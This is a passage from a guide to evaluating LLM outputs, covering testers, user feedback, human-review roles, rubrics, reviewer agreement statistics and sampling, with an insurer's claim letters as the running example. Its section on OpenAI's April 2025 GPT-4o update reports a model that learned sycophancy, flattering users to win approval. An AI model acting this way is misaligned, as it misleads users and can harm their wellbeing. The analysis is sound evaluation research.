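Testers depend heavily on experts to supply the correct answers, define prohibited topics, interpret borderline outputs and judge what counts as unfair. Zhou acknowledges that this can become a bottleneck and suggests two remedies. The first is to reuse expert work. One session with the claims handler can produce many test cases, which the testers can then run repeatedly without her. This is probably the testers' most valuable contribution. But the cases need maintenance. If the insurer raises the excess on its home policies, every stored answer that includes the old amount is wrong until someone who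 knows about the change corrects it.

The second remedy is to let software select unusual outputs for the experts to examine. This also saves time, but some of the tools Zhou suggests work by detecting inconsistency. If the model confuses burst pipes with floods every time, and the handler sees only what the software selects, she may never see that mistake.

OpenAI used a third remedy when it built GDPval. A generalist first checked that each proposed task met the project's requirements, and a specialist in the occupation then judged whether the task was realistic. Similarly, a junior clerk at the insurer can notice that a letter lacks appeal instructions and return it before the claims handler considers coverage.

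The main weakness of testing is that testers try only what somebody has thought of. Zhou accepts that red teaming can't guarantee complete coverage, and suggests that for high-risk uses companies also run a new system in "shadow" mode, recording its outputs on real work without acting on them. The insurer could have the model draft letters for a month while staff keep writing the ones customers receive. Zhou also acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated the framework across several organisations. Its parts are sensible and mostly familiar from other software testing, but there is no evidence yet on how many errors the whole framework would prevent.

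### Users

Customers do things that testers don't expect. One might describe two claims in a single email, or send a photograph of a form instead of the form itself. Customers can judge whether they understood a letter and whether it gives the facts of their own case correctly. They give feedback through complaints, ratings and phone calls. The employee who drafts letters with the LLM is also a user, and her edits may be the most useful feedback because they show exactly which sentences she thought were wrong.

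Users, like the customer with the burst pipe, often lack the knowledge to spot an error. They also have more reason to report some errors than others. A customer who receives £200 too little may complain, but one who receives £200 too much probably won't. An insurer that counted only complaints could conclude that its model's payouts were too low, even if the errors were equal in both directions.

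Ratings can also mislead because people rate whether they like an answer. A customer might give a thumbs-up to a friendly letter that grants a claim the policy doesn't cover, and a thumbs-down to a correct refusal. If the insurer then trained the model on those ratings, the model could learn to write pleasant letters that promise too much.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like this happened at OpenAI when its GPT-4o update made ChatGPT flatter its users. The company's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), shows that user ratings entered the process twice, first in training. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding some answers more than others, and for this update it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

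OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and that this probably amplified the effect.

OpenAI used ratings again in the A/B test, along with users' choices between answers shown side by side and data on how they used the product. The results looked good, but OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn approval, so users' approval was poor evidence that the training had gone well.

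OpenAI's quantitative tests without live users, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, also had reassuring results. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test that a new version had to pass.

The only warning came from expert testers, who felt a vague unease. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers who know its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Their expertise was in the model, but the most serious risks OpenAI later named, such as harm to mental health and emotional over-reliance, belong to other fields. A psychologist might have recognised the problem, though this is speculation.

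OpenAI decided to launch the update because of positive signals from the users who had tried it. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm by malicious users. It used tests for problems such as hallucination and deception mainly to track progress.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Users had therefore helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user who enjoys one flattering answer may find repeated flattery unsettling.

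In that first account, OpenAI said it would adjust its training and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, expand its evaluations, and let more users test models before release. Willison called the account “relatively thin”, and it omits the doubts some testers had expressed.

In the second account, a few days later, OpenAI announced changes to its review process. It promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and introduce an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

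The power to block a launch is the most important of these changes, because the decision-makers had received the testers' warning and overruled it. But both accounts come from OpenAI and describe what it intended to do, so they can't show how it handled the next vague warning.

With this case in mind, the insurer could count good customer ratings as evidence that the letters are clear and polite, but never as evidence that the sums are right. If a tester thought a new version of the model had become oddly apologetic, she could hold the release for a day while a claims handler read 30 of its letters to check whether it had also started accepting claims it should refuse.

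### What the human is there for

Experts, testers and users all help find errors, but an organisation may want a person in the process for other reasons. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles that lawmakers might have in mind when they require human involvement. The examples in the table apply these roles to the insurer.

| Role | What the person is there to do | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|
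| Corrective | Improve the system's decisions | A claims handler changes a wrong sum |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A manager halts the mailing when every letter carries the same name |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | A handler explains a refusal to the customer |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | Someone reads a widow's claim before the company refuses it |
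| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | A named manager answers for the letters |
| Stand-in | Show that the organisation has done something about the risk | The company can tell a regulator that staff “review” the letters |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Every refusal waits a day for a signature |
| “Warm body” | Keep a human job | The clerks stay after the LLM arrives |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | An agent enters a caller's story and explains the result |

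A person in the corrective role may fix a plain mistake, correct a systematic bias, or notice that a generally sound answer doesn't fit the case in front of her. Crootof and colleagues illustrate the last with a system that assesses the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that her patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions would have to adjust the estimate.

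Their example of plain error correction comes from Michigan, where a system called MIDAS accused people of unemployment benefit fraud and started taking money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44 per cent were still wrong. The reviewers appear to have helped, although their cases may have differed from the others. They were still a weak safeguard, because so many wrong accusations got past them.

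A person needs different powers for different roles. To correct errors, she must be able to change the result, and some laws require that she have this authority. To justify a decision, she must understand how the system reached it, but she doesn't need to be able to change it. Someone whose only role is to take the blame, whom Crootof and colleagues call a "liability sponge", may need no power at all. The role also limits who can fill it. The insurer's tester can correct a fault that affects thousands of letters, but she can't show the widow the respect of deciding her claim personally, because the tester may never see it.

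One person can fill several roles, and those roles may conflict. Suppose the insurer has promised its clerks that none of them will lose their job to the LLM, so it keeps a clerk reviewing every letter. She corrects 20 of the 100 faulty letters, but she also spoils 30 good ones by changing correct sums. Customers now receive 110 faulty letters instead of 100. The company should take her off the task if her role is to correct errors, but not if it is to keep her employed.

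Crootof and colleagues point out that the warm-body role puts the worth of the person in the loop ahead of the people the system affects. They also warn that professions often defend their jobs by claiming they are needed to catch errors. An insurer that accepted this argument would keep trying to make the clerk a better proofreader. If it admitted it wanted to protect her job, it could buy a better model and move her to the phones to explain refusals to customers.

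## Criteria for judging outputs and agreement between reviewers

The insurer must define a good letter before it can say that a clerk corrected 20 letters and spoiled 30. Companies often start with a broad criterion such as “the letter should be clear”. Two reviewers can agree with that and still grade the same letter differently, because one looks for short sentences and the other checks whether the letter tells the customer what to do next.

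### From a wish to a rubric item

The insurer can start by finding out what happens when a letter is unclear. If customers phone to ask how much they will receive, when the money will arrive and how to appeal, the rubric should have a separate item for each question. A reviewer who had to give one verdict on all three might forgive a missing date that her colleague wouldn't.

Each item should describe something a reviewer can point to. "The payment is clear" could become "The first paragraph gives the total payment in pounds, and the sum matches the claim file." Reviewers also need rules for awkward cases. For example, if the insurer pays in two instalments, the letter must give the total as well as the two parts. Showing reviewers one letter that passes and one that narrowly fails will often explain an item better than more instructions. To test the rubric, the insurer can have two people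 who didn't help write it judge the same ten old letters, and see where their verdicts differ.

A rubric can be too long as well as too short. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese benchmark, or standard test, for medical LLMs, with a separate rubric for each of its 2,500 cases. In a pilot, short rubrics missed important content and long ones spread the score over minor details. Most cases needed 28 to 32 criteria, so the team settled on 30. Some criteria, such as those on safety, apply to many cases, but about 42 per cent appear in only one. The insurer's letters are shorter and more alike, so ten criteria might be enough. Some, such as stating the right sum, would apply to every letter, while stating the flood excess would apply only to letters about flood damage.

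Zheng and colleagues give all 30 criteria equal weight, and acknowledge that this ignores how serious each failure is. The insurer's rubric therefore needs weights, or a rule to reject any letter with certain failures, such as a false exclusion, however well it does on the other criteria.

The same team asked physicians to write their own answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians graded them. On average, the answers met only about 10 of the 30 criteria. The physicians may still have answered well, since a rubric can list far more than a doctor would normally put in a reply. The low scores are a good reason for the insurer to try its rubric first on letters that its best handlers wrote before the LLM arrived. If most of those letters fail, the rubric is probably too demanding.

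### Pass/fail, scales and comparisons

A reviewer can give three main kinds of verdict.

| Type of judgement | What the reviewer decides | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | Whether the letter meets the criterion | Sums, dates, required wording | An error of £1 counts the same as an error of £1,000 |
| Scaled | How good the letter is, or how serious a fault is | Severity, tone | One reviewer's 3 may be another's 4 |
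| Pairwise | Which of two letters is better | Choosing between two models | The better letter may still be unfit to send |

Pass/fail verdicts are the easiest to act on, because the decision that follows, such as whether to send a letter to a customer, is also yes or no. A scale keeps more information, but each point needs a description. On a severity scale, 1 could mean the customer wouldn't notice the fault, 3 that she would have to phone, and 5 that she would lose money.

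In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer doesn't have to define quality, which helps when nobody can put it into words, but irrelevant features can influence her choice. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite evidence that both people and LLMs shift their preference towards answers with fake references or rich formatting, whether or not the answers are correct. The insurer could use pass/fail items for most of its rubric, add a severity score for each failure, and keep pairwise comparisons for choosing between models whose letters already pass.

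### HealthBench: rubrics written by physicians

OpenAI used pass/fail items in HealthBench, a benchmark for medical answers that it released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the benchmark contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The physicians' rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

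Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and a grader decides only whether the answer meets it. For a conversation about chest pain, a rubric might award points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and deduct them for advising her to wait until morning. Negative points partly solve the problem of equal weights, because a dangerous sentence can cancel the credit for several helpful ones.

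Most of the criteria are specific to one conversation, but OpenAI also had physicians apply 34 shared "consensus criteria" to many answers. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Usually two physicians had judged the same answer on the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases.

A few unusually strict or lenient physicians explained little of the disagreement. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 per cent. The remaining variation, about 82 per cent, came from differences between cases, how individual physicians reacted to particular cases, and inconsistency. Physicians mostly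 agreed about clearly good or bad answers and split over borderline ones.

The disagreement rate was 28.0 per cent in conversations that physicians had separately tagged as lacking context or containing ambiguous wording. It was 13.4 per cent where the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, almost the same as where there was no uncertainty (13.2 per cent). This is another reason to give the insurer's reviewers the full claim file, though doing so won't settle most disagreements, because the tags explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

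Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how often a physician would have changed her own grade, because none of them graded the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. The insurer could easily check this by including a few of last month's letters in this month's pile.

*GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted their criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. GAPS generates its own rubrics automatically from clinical guidelines. The objection is fair even if one prefers human authors, and a company can address it by recording a reason for each criterion. For “names the right exclusion”, the insurer could cite the policy clause and note that a mistake can cause the customer to lose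 her claim.

OpenAI has since released *HealthBench Professional*, a successor for questions from clinicians. At least three physicians wrote each rubric and resolved their disagreements over three phases. *MDIA* (2026), which tests its authors' own medical system on the benchmark's 525 tasks, reports that answers written by physicians scored 43.7 out of 100, while OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0. As with the Chinese benchmark, physicians scored rather poorly on rubrics that other physicians had written.

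The successor also deducts about 2.9 points for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. The *MDIA* team responded by instructing its system to write less. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, and the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7. Developers will adapt their systems to whatever a rubric rewards, so an item only loosely connected with quality can do harm.

### EvalGen and criteria drift

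Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that writing a rubric is hard to separate from applying it. They had built EvalGen, a program that helps developers create automatic checks for LLM outputs.

The developer begins with the prompt, the instructions that produce the outputs. She can write criteria herself, ask an LLM to suggest some, or grade at least five outputs first. Once she has edited the list, the LLM writes several candidate checks for each criterion. A check can be code, which is good for counting words, or a question for another LLM, which is better for judging tone. While EvalGen runs these candidates, the developer grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen then selects the check for each criterion that best matches her grades and shows her a report card.

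The report card uses two measures for the selected set of checks. An output fails the set if it fails any one check.

Coverage = bad outputs that fail ÷ all bad outputs

False failure rate = good outputs that fail ÷ all good outputs

EvalGen combines the two as the harmonic mean of coverage and 1 minus the false failure rate. This average is low if either number is low, so a check can't score well by failing everything or passing everything.

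Shankar and colleagues first tested EvalGen without outside users. Two of them graded 84 summaries of medical conversations and 100 product descriptions by hand, and the team gave EvalGen 16 of the grades from each set. They compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier program that chooses criteria without human help.

| Outputs | Program | Checks | Coverage | False failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
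| Medical summaries | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% |
| Medical summaries | SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% |
| Product descriptions | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% |
| Product descriptions | SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% |

Human help with the criteria improved coverage on one task but only reduced the number of checks on the other. Neither result is good enough for the insurer to rely on. At the rates for the medical summaries, the insurer's checks would stop 33 of the 100 faulty letters, along with 990 of the 9,900 good ones.

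Shankar and colleagues then watched nine practitioners, who had all built LLM systems for a company or product, use the program. They had up to 40 minutes to create checks for a system that read tweets and listed up to three well-known people or things in each, leaving out hashtags. Seven started with criteria, mostly the LLM's suggestions, and the other two chose to grade outputs first. One of the seven later said the program should make everyone look at 20 outputs before doing anything else.

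The participants changed their minds about what they wanted as they graded. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For instance, two began with the rule that every item on the list must be a proper noun, but after reading some outputs, they wanted to require this of only most items. Another noticed that the system sometimes turned “#Nike” into “Nike” and wondered whether the ban on hashtags covered this, saying, “I think it's hard to know until you see it.”

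Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they change those criteria as they grade. Two other participants disagreed about whether “Nike” should be on the list, but everyone had thought the words “no hashtags” were clear until a real output exposed the gap, so more careful drafting wouldn't have prevented the drift. A new model can also make new kinds of mistakes, which need new items.

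A study of nine experienced developers working for less than an hour on one small task can't show how long drift lasts or how much it alters an error rate. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, but they didn't test this. They point out that teachers also revise their marking schemes as they read students' work. Baltes and colleagues likewise recommend revising the rating rules after each round of grading. This independent advice is consistent with the finding of drift, but it isn't a test of it.

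### Versions and regrading

Written criteria are still useful despite drift, but the insurer has to track the changes. Each version of the rubric needs a number and a date, and each verdict should record which version the reviewer used. When an item changes, reviewers should regrade earlier letters on that item.

Suppose the handlers found 3 faulty letters among September's 300 using version 1 of the rubric. The insurer then adds an item about letters to customers who have died, and the handlers find 6 among October's 300 using version 2. When they check September's letters against the new item, they find 2 more faulty ones, which makes 5. Most of the increase therefore came from the change in the rubric, and the remaining difference of one letter is too small to show that the model has become worse. The recheck takes far less time than the original review because the handlers have to check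 only the new item.

Some changes to the rubric lower the standard. The participants who replaced "all" with "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have got used to the system's mistakes, and we can't tell which from their grades. The insurer should record a reason for every change, and "the model often fails this item" is a bad reason. It should also stop changing the rubric before any important decision. For example, reviewers can revise the rubric on one batch of letters, then apply the final version to a fresh batch to decide whether to release a new model.

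### Cohen's kappa

Once the rubric is stable, the insurer can measure whether two reviewers apply it alike. Suppose two handlers independently grade the same 100 letters.

| | Second handler accepts | Second handler rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First handler accepts | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First handler rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 letters, so their raw agreement is 90 per cent. But both accept most letters, and would often agree by chance. If each accepted 90 per cent of letters at random, both would accept 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9) and both would reject 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1), so they would agree on 82 per cent.

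Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the two handlers, this is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is low here despite the 90 per cent agreement because both handlers rejected only 5 of the 15 letters that at least one of them rejected.

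A report should therefore state which measure of agreement it uses. *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (Wagner, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of the software-engineering guidelines, offered researchers a model sentence that mentions an "inter-rater reliability of 90 %". A reader can't tell whether that is raw agreement, which might correspond to a kappa of only 0.44, or agreement corrected for chance, for which 90% would be excellent.

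Correcting for chance also makes the agreement in HealthBench look weaker. Its physicians judged that answers met the criterion 77 per cent of the time, so chance agreement would be about 65 per cent. They agreed in 77.5 per cent of cases, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. This estimate is rough because it combines criteria with different pass rates and treats every case as if it had two graders.

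Kappa becomes unstable when errors are rare. Suppose the two handlers grade 300 letters and each rejects 3. If they agree on 2 of those, kappa is 0.66. If they agree on only 1, it falls to 0.33, although raw agreement is about 99 per cent in both cases. To measure agreement properly, the insurer should use a separate set of letters that includes many more faulty ones, and report the make-up of that set with the result.

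### Krippendorff's alpha and how much agreement is enough

Cohen's kappa works for two reviewers who grade the same outputs. If the insurer has three handlers and each letter goes to only two of them, it can use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of reviewers and copes with missing grades:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha can also give more weight to disagreements between ratings that are further apart on a scale, so that a 1 and a 5 count as a worse disagreement than a 4 and a 5. For the 100 letters above, alpha is about 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

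Baltes and colleagues adopt Klaus Krippendorff's thresholds for the alpha measure named after him. He considers data reliable at an alpha of 0.8 or higher, recommends drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.8, and recommends discarding data below 0.667. The two handlers' alpha is well below 0.667.

To improve agreement, Baltes and colleagues suggest that two or three experts first judge a group of items together, discussing each one and writing down rules. The group should be small enough to finish in one to three hours. In each later round, the experts grade a new group independently, calculate their agreement, meet to resolve differences, and revise the rules to prevent the same disagreements from recurring. Once their agreement reaches the target and stays there for two or three groups, one person can grade the rest alone.

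A single judge is acceptable from the start only if the judgement rests on widely accepted ideas and involves little conflict of values. The guidelines' example is marking which names in a program contain abbreviations. At the insurer, one clerk could check whether letters include the appeals phone number, but at first two handlers should judge whether a refusal is fair.

Researchers should explain an alpha below 0.8 because it can have different causes. If the reviewers never met to discuss their differences, Baltes and colleagues see cause for concern, because discussion is the obvious remedy. If the reviewers followed the whole procedure and still reached only 0.7, the task may be hard to judge consistently, and the researchers should report this as a limitation. In that case, the insurer would also need to treat its monthly error rate as a rough figure.

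Even an alpha of 0.95 doesn't show that the reviewers are measuring the right thing. The insurer could define a clear letter as one with no sentence longer than 20 words. Two strangers would agree almost perfectly about which letters pass, but a letter made of short sentences can still confuse the customer. To check whether the item is valid, the insurer could give some letters to 20 customers and ask how much they will receive and how they would appeal. If customers understand the letters that fail as well as those that pass, the insurer should drop the item.

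Agreement between models needs the same caution. Baltes and colleagues describe research in which three LLMs agreed with one another more than human annotators did on some tasks, but agreed poorly with people on others.

### Adjudication

When two handlers disagree about a letter, someone has to decide which verdict stands. This is called adjudication. Each handler should save her verdict before seeing her colleague's. The insurer should calculate kappa or alpha from these first verdicts, because the handlers will usually agree once they have talked.

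The reviewers then compare reasons, each pointing to the sentence in the letter and the rubric item that led to her verdict. Often one of them has misread a figure and will change her mind. If the claim file lacks a fact they need, they should get it rather than guess. If they still disagree, a senior colleague decides and writes down why. The original verdicts stay in the record so the insurer can later see which rubric items cause disagreement.

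Disagreement that comes from a bad rubric tends to occur on particular items. Suppose the handlers keep disagreeing about whether letters give the payment date "prominently". One thinks the date must be in the first paragraph, while the other accepts a date in bold type on the second page. Neither feels strongly about it. The insurer can choose one meaning, rewrite the item and regrade the letters it affects.

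Improving a rubric's wording doesn't resolve a conflict of values between reviewers. Suppose a customer claims for a burst pipe, and her policy would also pay for a hotel while her home dries out. The letter offers the right sum for the damage but doesn't mention the hotel. One handler rejects the letter because the customer could miss out on money she is entitled to, while another accepts it because it correctly answers the claim she made. Both understand the rubric and know the facts, and each can explain the other's position.

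A senior handler could break the tie for this letter, but the choice affects thousands of customers and what the company pays out, so whoever is responsible for how the insurer treats its customers should make it. Once that person has decided, reviewers can treat the answer as an ordinary pass/fail item. A majority vote among the handlers would only reflect who happened to be on the panel. Baltes and colleagues advise researchers to describe reviewers' backgrounds when values are involved. The insurer has a particular reason to do so, since all its handlers work for the company that pays the claims.

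When nobody has the authority or a good enough reason to impose one answer, the insurer can keep both verdicts and report the disputed letters separately from the faulty ones. Borgohain and Mariathas warn that reducing physicians' verdicts to a single "correct" one can make a model look wrong when its output only matches the minority verdict.

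## Choosing which outputs are reviewed

Even reviewers who agree perfectly can judge only the letters they receive, so someone has to choose which of the 10,000 to send them. To separate the effect of that choice from the reviewers' skill, the calculations here assume that reviewers notice every serious error in the letters they read. Real reviewers miss some, so they catch fewer errors than the calculations suggest.

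The insurer may want to stop faulty letters, or it may want to know how many there are. A review gate helps stop them, because a reviewer can correct a letter before the customer gets it, but it is not much use for estimating their number. A random sample gives a better estimate because the letters in it resemble the ones nobody read, though it is not much use for stopping faulty letters.

### What a random sample can show

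Suppose a share p of the letters is faulty. A letter drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n such letters are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the reviewers see at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Letters read | Chance of seeing an error if 100 letters in 10,000 are faulty | Chance if 10 in 10,000 are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
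| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99% | 63% |

The formula also works for a single kind of error. If one faulty instruction spoils 60 letters a month, a random sample of 300 has about an 84 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

Now suppose the reviewers read 300 random letters and find nothing wrong. To see how high the error rate could still be, the insurer can look for the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

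(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the rule of three. For 300 letters, it gives an upper bound of 1 per cent on the error rate, at 95 per cent confidence. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty samples of that size would contain no errors.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without cutting a bile duct can't rule out an injury rate of 5 per cent. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar mathematics to safety tests of AI models. If a model that produces harmful output 1 per cent of the time is too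 dangerous to release, requiring 299 trials with no harmful output keeps the chance of wrongly passing it below 5 per cent. This holds only if the trials are roughly independent and the test inputs resemble those the model will get in use.

A sample with no failures gives an upper bound on the failure rate rather than an estimate of it. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes tests in which 2,000 runs of a model typically produced no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate was probably below 0.15 per cent, but the tests couldn't show whether further training had made failures rarer.

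Random sampling is impractical for very rare errors. Suppose one letter in 10,000 reveals another customer's medical details. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the insurer would need to review 30,000 letters, its whole output for three months, and find no such error. Kaur calculates that after 520 trials without a failure, a tester should be only slightly more inclined to believe that a model fails once in 2,000 trials than once in 1,000. At such low rates, a single failure is stronger evidence than a test with no failures. The insurer would do better to test for these leaks directly, as its testers already do with planted bank details.

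Even when the reviewers find errors, the estimate is rough. Three faulty letters in 300 suggest a rate of 1 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, or from 20 to 290 faulty letters a month. The reviewers would have to read about four times as many letters to halve the width of that interval.

Sampling also stops very few errors. If the reviewers correct only the faulty letters among the 300 they read, about 97 of the 100 faulty letters remain. To stop half the errors by reading letters at random, they would have to read 5,000.

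### Why convenient samples don't support an estimate

All these calculations require that every letter had the same chance of selection. Reading more letters reduces the effect of luck, but it can't correct for a bad way of choosing them. Suppose the manager reads the 3,000 shortest letters, because they take less time, and finds no errors. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, but this could be wrong because short letters tend to deal with simple claims, and all 100 errors could be in the other 7,000 letters.

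Reviewing only recent letters causes a similar problem. If she reads all the letters from the last two days of the month and no others, she will miss the errors from a storm in the first week or from a model update that the supplier withdrew on the 20th.

Letters that customers complain about are more likely to contain errors than the average letter, so reading them is a sensible way to find errors. But it's a poor way to estimate how common errors are, because customers seldom report those in their own favour. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The guidance recommends applying the rule of three to the patients in the drug's trials,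 although this can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

### Reading the riskiest letters first

The insurer usually knows something about a letter before anyone reads it, such as whether it refuses a claim. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 letters are refusals, and these contain 60 of the 100 errors. If reviewers read every refusal before it goes out, they stop 60 errors with a tenth of the work of reading every letter. A random sample of 1,000 letters would contain only about 10 errors.

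The insurer can't learn about the other 9,000 letters from the refusals, so it also needs a sample of those letters. Dividing outputs into groups and sampling each separately is called stratified sampling. Suppose the insurer samples 150 letters from each group before it introduces the gate for refusals.

| Group | Letters | Faulty letters | Error rate | Errors expected in a sample of 150 | Letters that each sampled letter represents |
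|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 9 | 6.7 |
| All others | 9,000 | 40 | 0.44% | 0.67 | 60 |

If someone simply adds up the results, there are 9.67 errors in 300 letters, a rate of 3.2 per cent. That is more than three times the true rate, because refusals make up half the sample but only a tenth of the letters. To correct this, the insurer weights each group's error rate by the group's share of all letters:

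(0.1 × 6%) + (0.9 × 0.44%) = 1%

The 150 other letters will contain two-thirds of an error on average, so the reviewers will usually find none or one, and each one they find adds 60 to the estimated number of faulty letters. The weighted figure is right on average but can be well off in any one month. If the insurer mainly wants the overall error rate, reviewing about 85 refusals and 215 other letters gives a slightly more precise estimate, since the larger group contributes more of the uncertainty.

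In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, Metzger (2026) used a plan of this kind on 46,479 LLM translations from Pali, the classical language of Theravada Buddhism. He ranked the translations by a preliminary risk score, took the riskiest 500, and drew another 500 from each of five larger groups. Of these 3,000 translations, 6.9 per cent had a major error, such as a reversed meaning. After weighting, the estimate for the whole collection was 2.9 per cent.

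A panel of three LLMs judged which translations were wrong, so these figures are approximate. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, checked 500 of the translations and agreed with 85 of the panel's 117 verdicts of major error.

His results also show the danger of reading only the riskiest group. That group had a major-error rate of 28 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent in the safest group, but it was so small that it contained only about a tenth of all major errors. About 60 per cent of major errors were outside the top fifth of the ranking, in translations that the preliminary score rated as fairly safe.

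The insurer could therefore read all 1,000 refusals before sending them, along with a random 300 of the 9,000 other letters. If the sample contains one error, the best estimate is 30 errors among the 9,000, in addition to the 60 the reviewers corrected. For reviews that use an automated grader, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests giving people fewer outputs from groups where the grader predicts human ratings well and more from groups where it doesn't.

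### What should trigger a review

Refusing a claim is one possible reason to send a letter to a reviewer. The insurer could use several others.

| Trigger | Letters it would select | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Refusals, and payments above £10,000 | Ignores frequent small errors |
| Irreversibility | Letters that disclose medical details to a third party | Someone has to foresee what can't be undone |
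| Novelty | Letters about a policy launched last week | The model also makes mistakes on familiar claims |
| The model's own uncertainty | Drafts that the model gives less than 80 per cent confidence | Misses confident errors |
| Disagreement between repeated answers | Claims for which five drafts give different sums | Misses errors that the model repeats |

Stakes and irreversibility concern how much harm an error would do, while the other triggers concern how likely an error is. The insurer needs both, because the expected harm from an unread letter is the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a wrongful refusal costs a customer £1,000 on average. With a 6 per cent error rate, the expected harm is £60 a letter. A faulty acknowledgement might cost the customer £5 in phone calls, so with an error rate of 0.44 per cent the expected harm is about 2p. If reading a letter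 takes five minutes of a handler's time, at a cost of £3, the handler should read the refusals and leave the acknowledgements to the sample.

Whether a mistake can be reversed also affects when the review should happen. If an insurer sends a letter offering £200 too little, it can review the letter a week later and send the difference. A later review can't retrieve medical details posted to the wrong person, so letters containing them should be reviewed before they are sent.

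Another advantage of choosing outputs by their stakes is that the insurer can write the rule without any input from the model, so the rule still works if a new model is more confident, or confident about different things.

Metzger scored each passage's novelty from the Pali text alone, giving high scores to passages with rare words, few stock phrases and little resemblance to other passages. If reviewers read only the fifth of the translations with the highest novelty scores, they would find an estimated 48.7 per cent of the major errors, compared with 20 per cent for a random fifth. If they instead read the fifth that differed most from two other models' versions, they would find 40.9 per cent. Combining the two methods, with more weight on novelty, would raise this to 60.6 per cent, or 54.9 per cent when he tested the combination on passages he hadn't used to set the weights.

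This is better than chance, but even with the combined score, only 8.9 per cent of the translations sent for review would have a major error, so reviewers would spend most of their time on translations without one. Scores from stronger models acting as automated graders did better.

### How well uncertainty signals find errors

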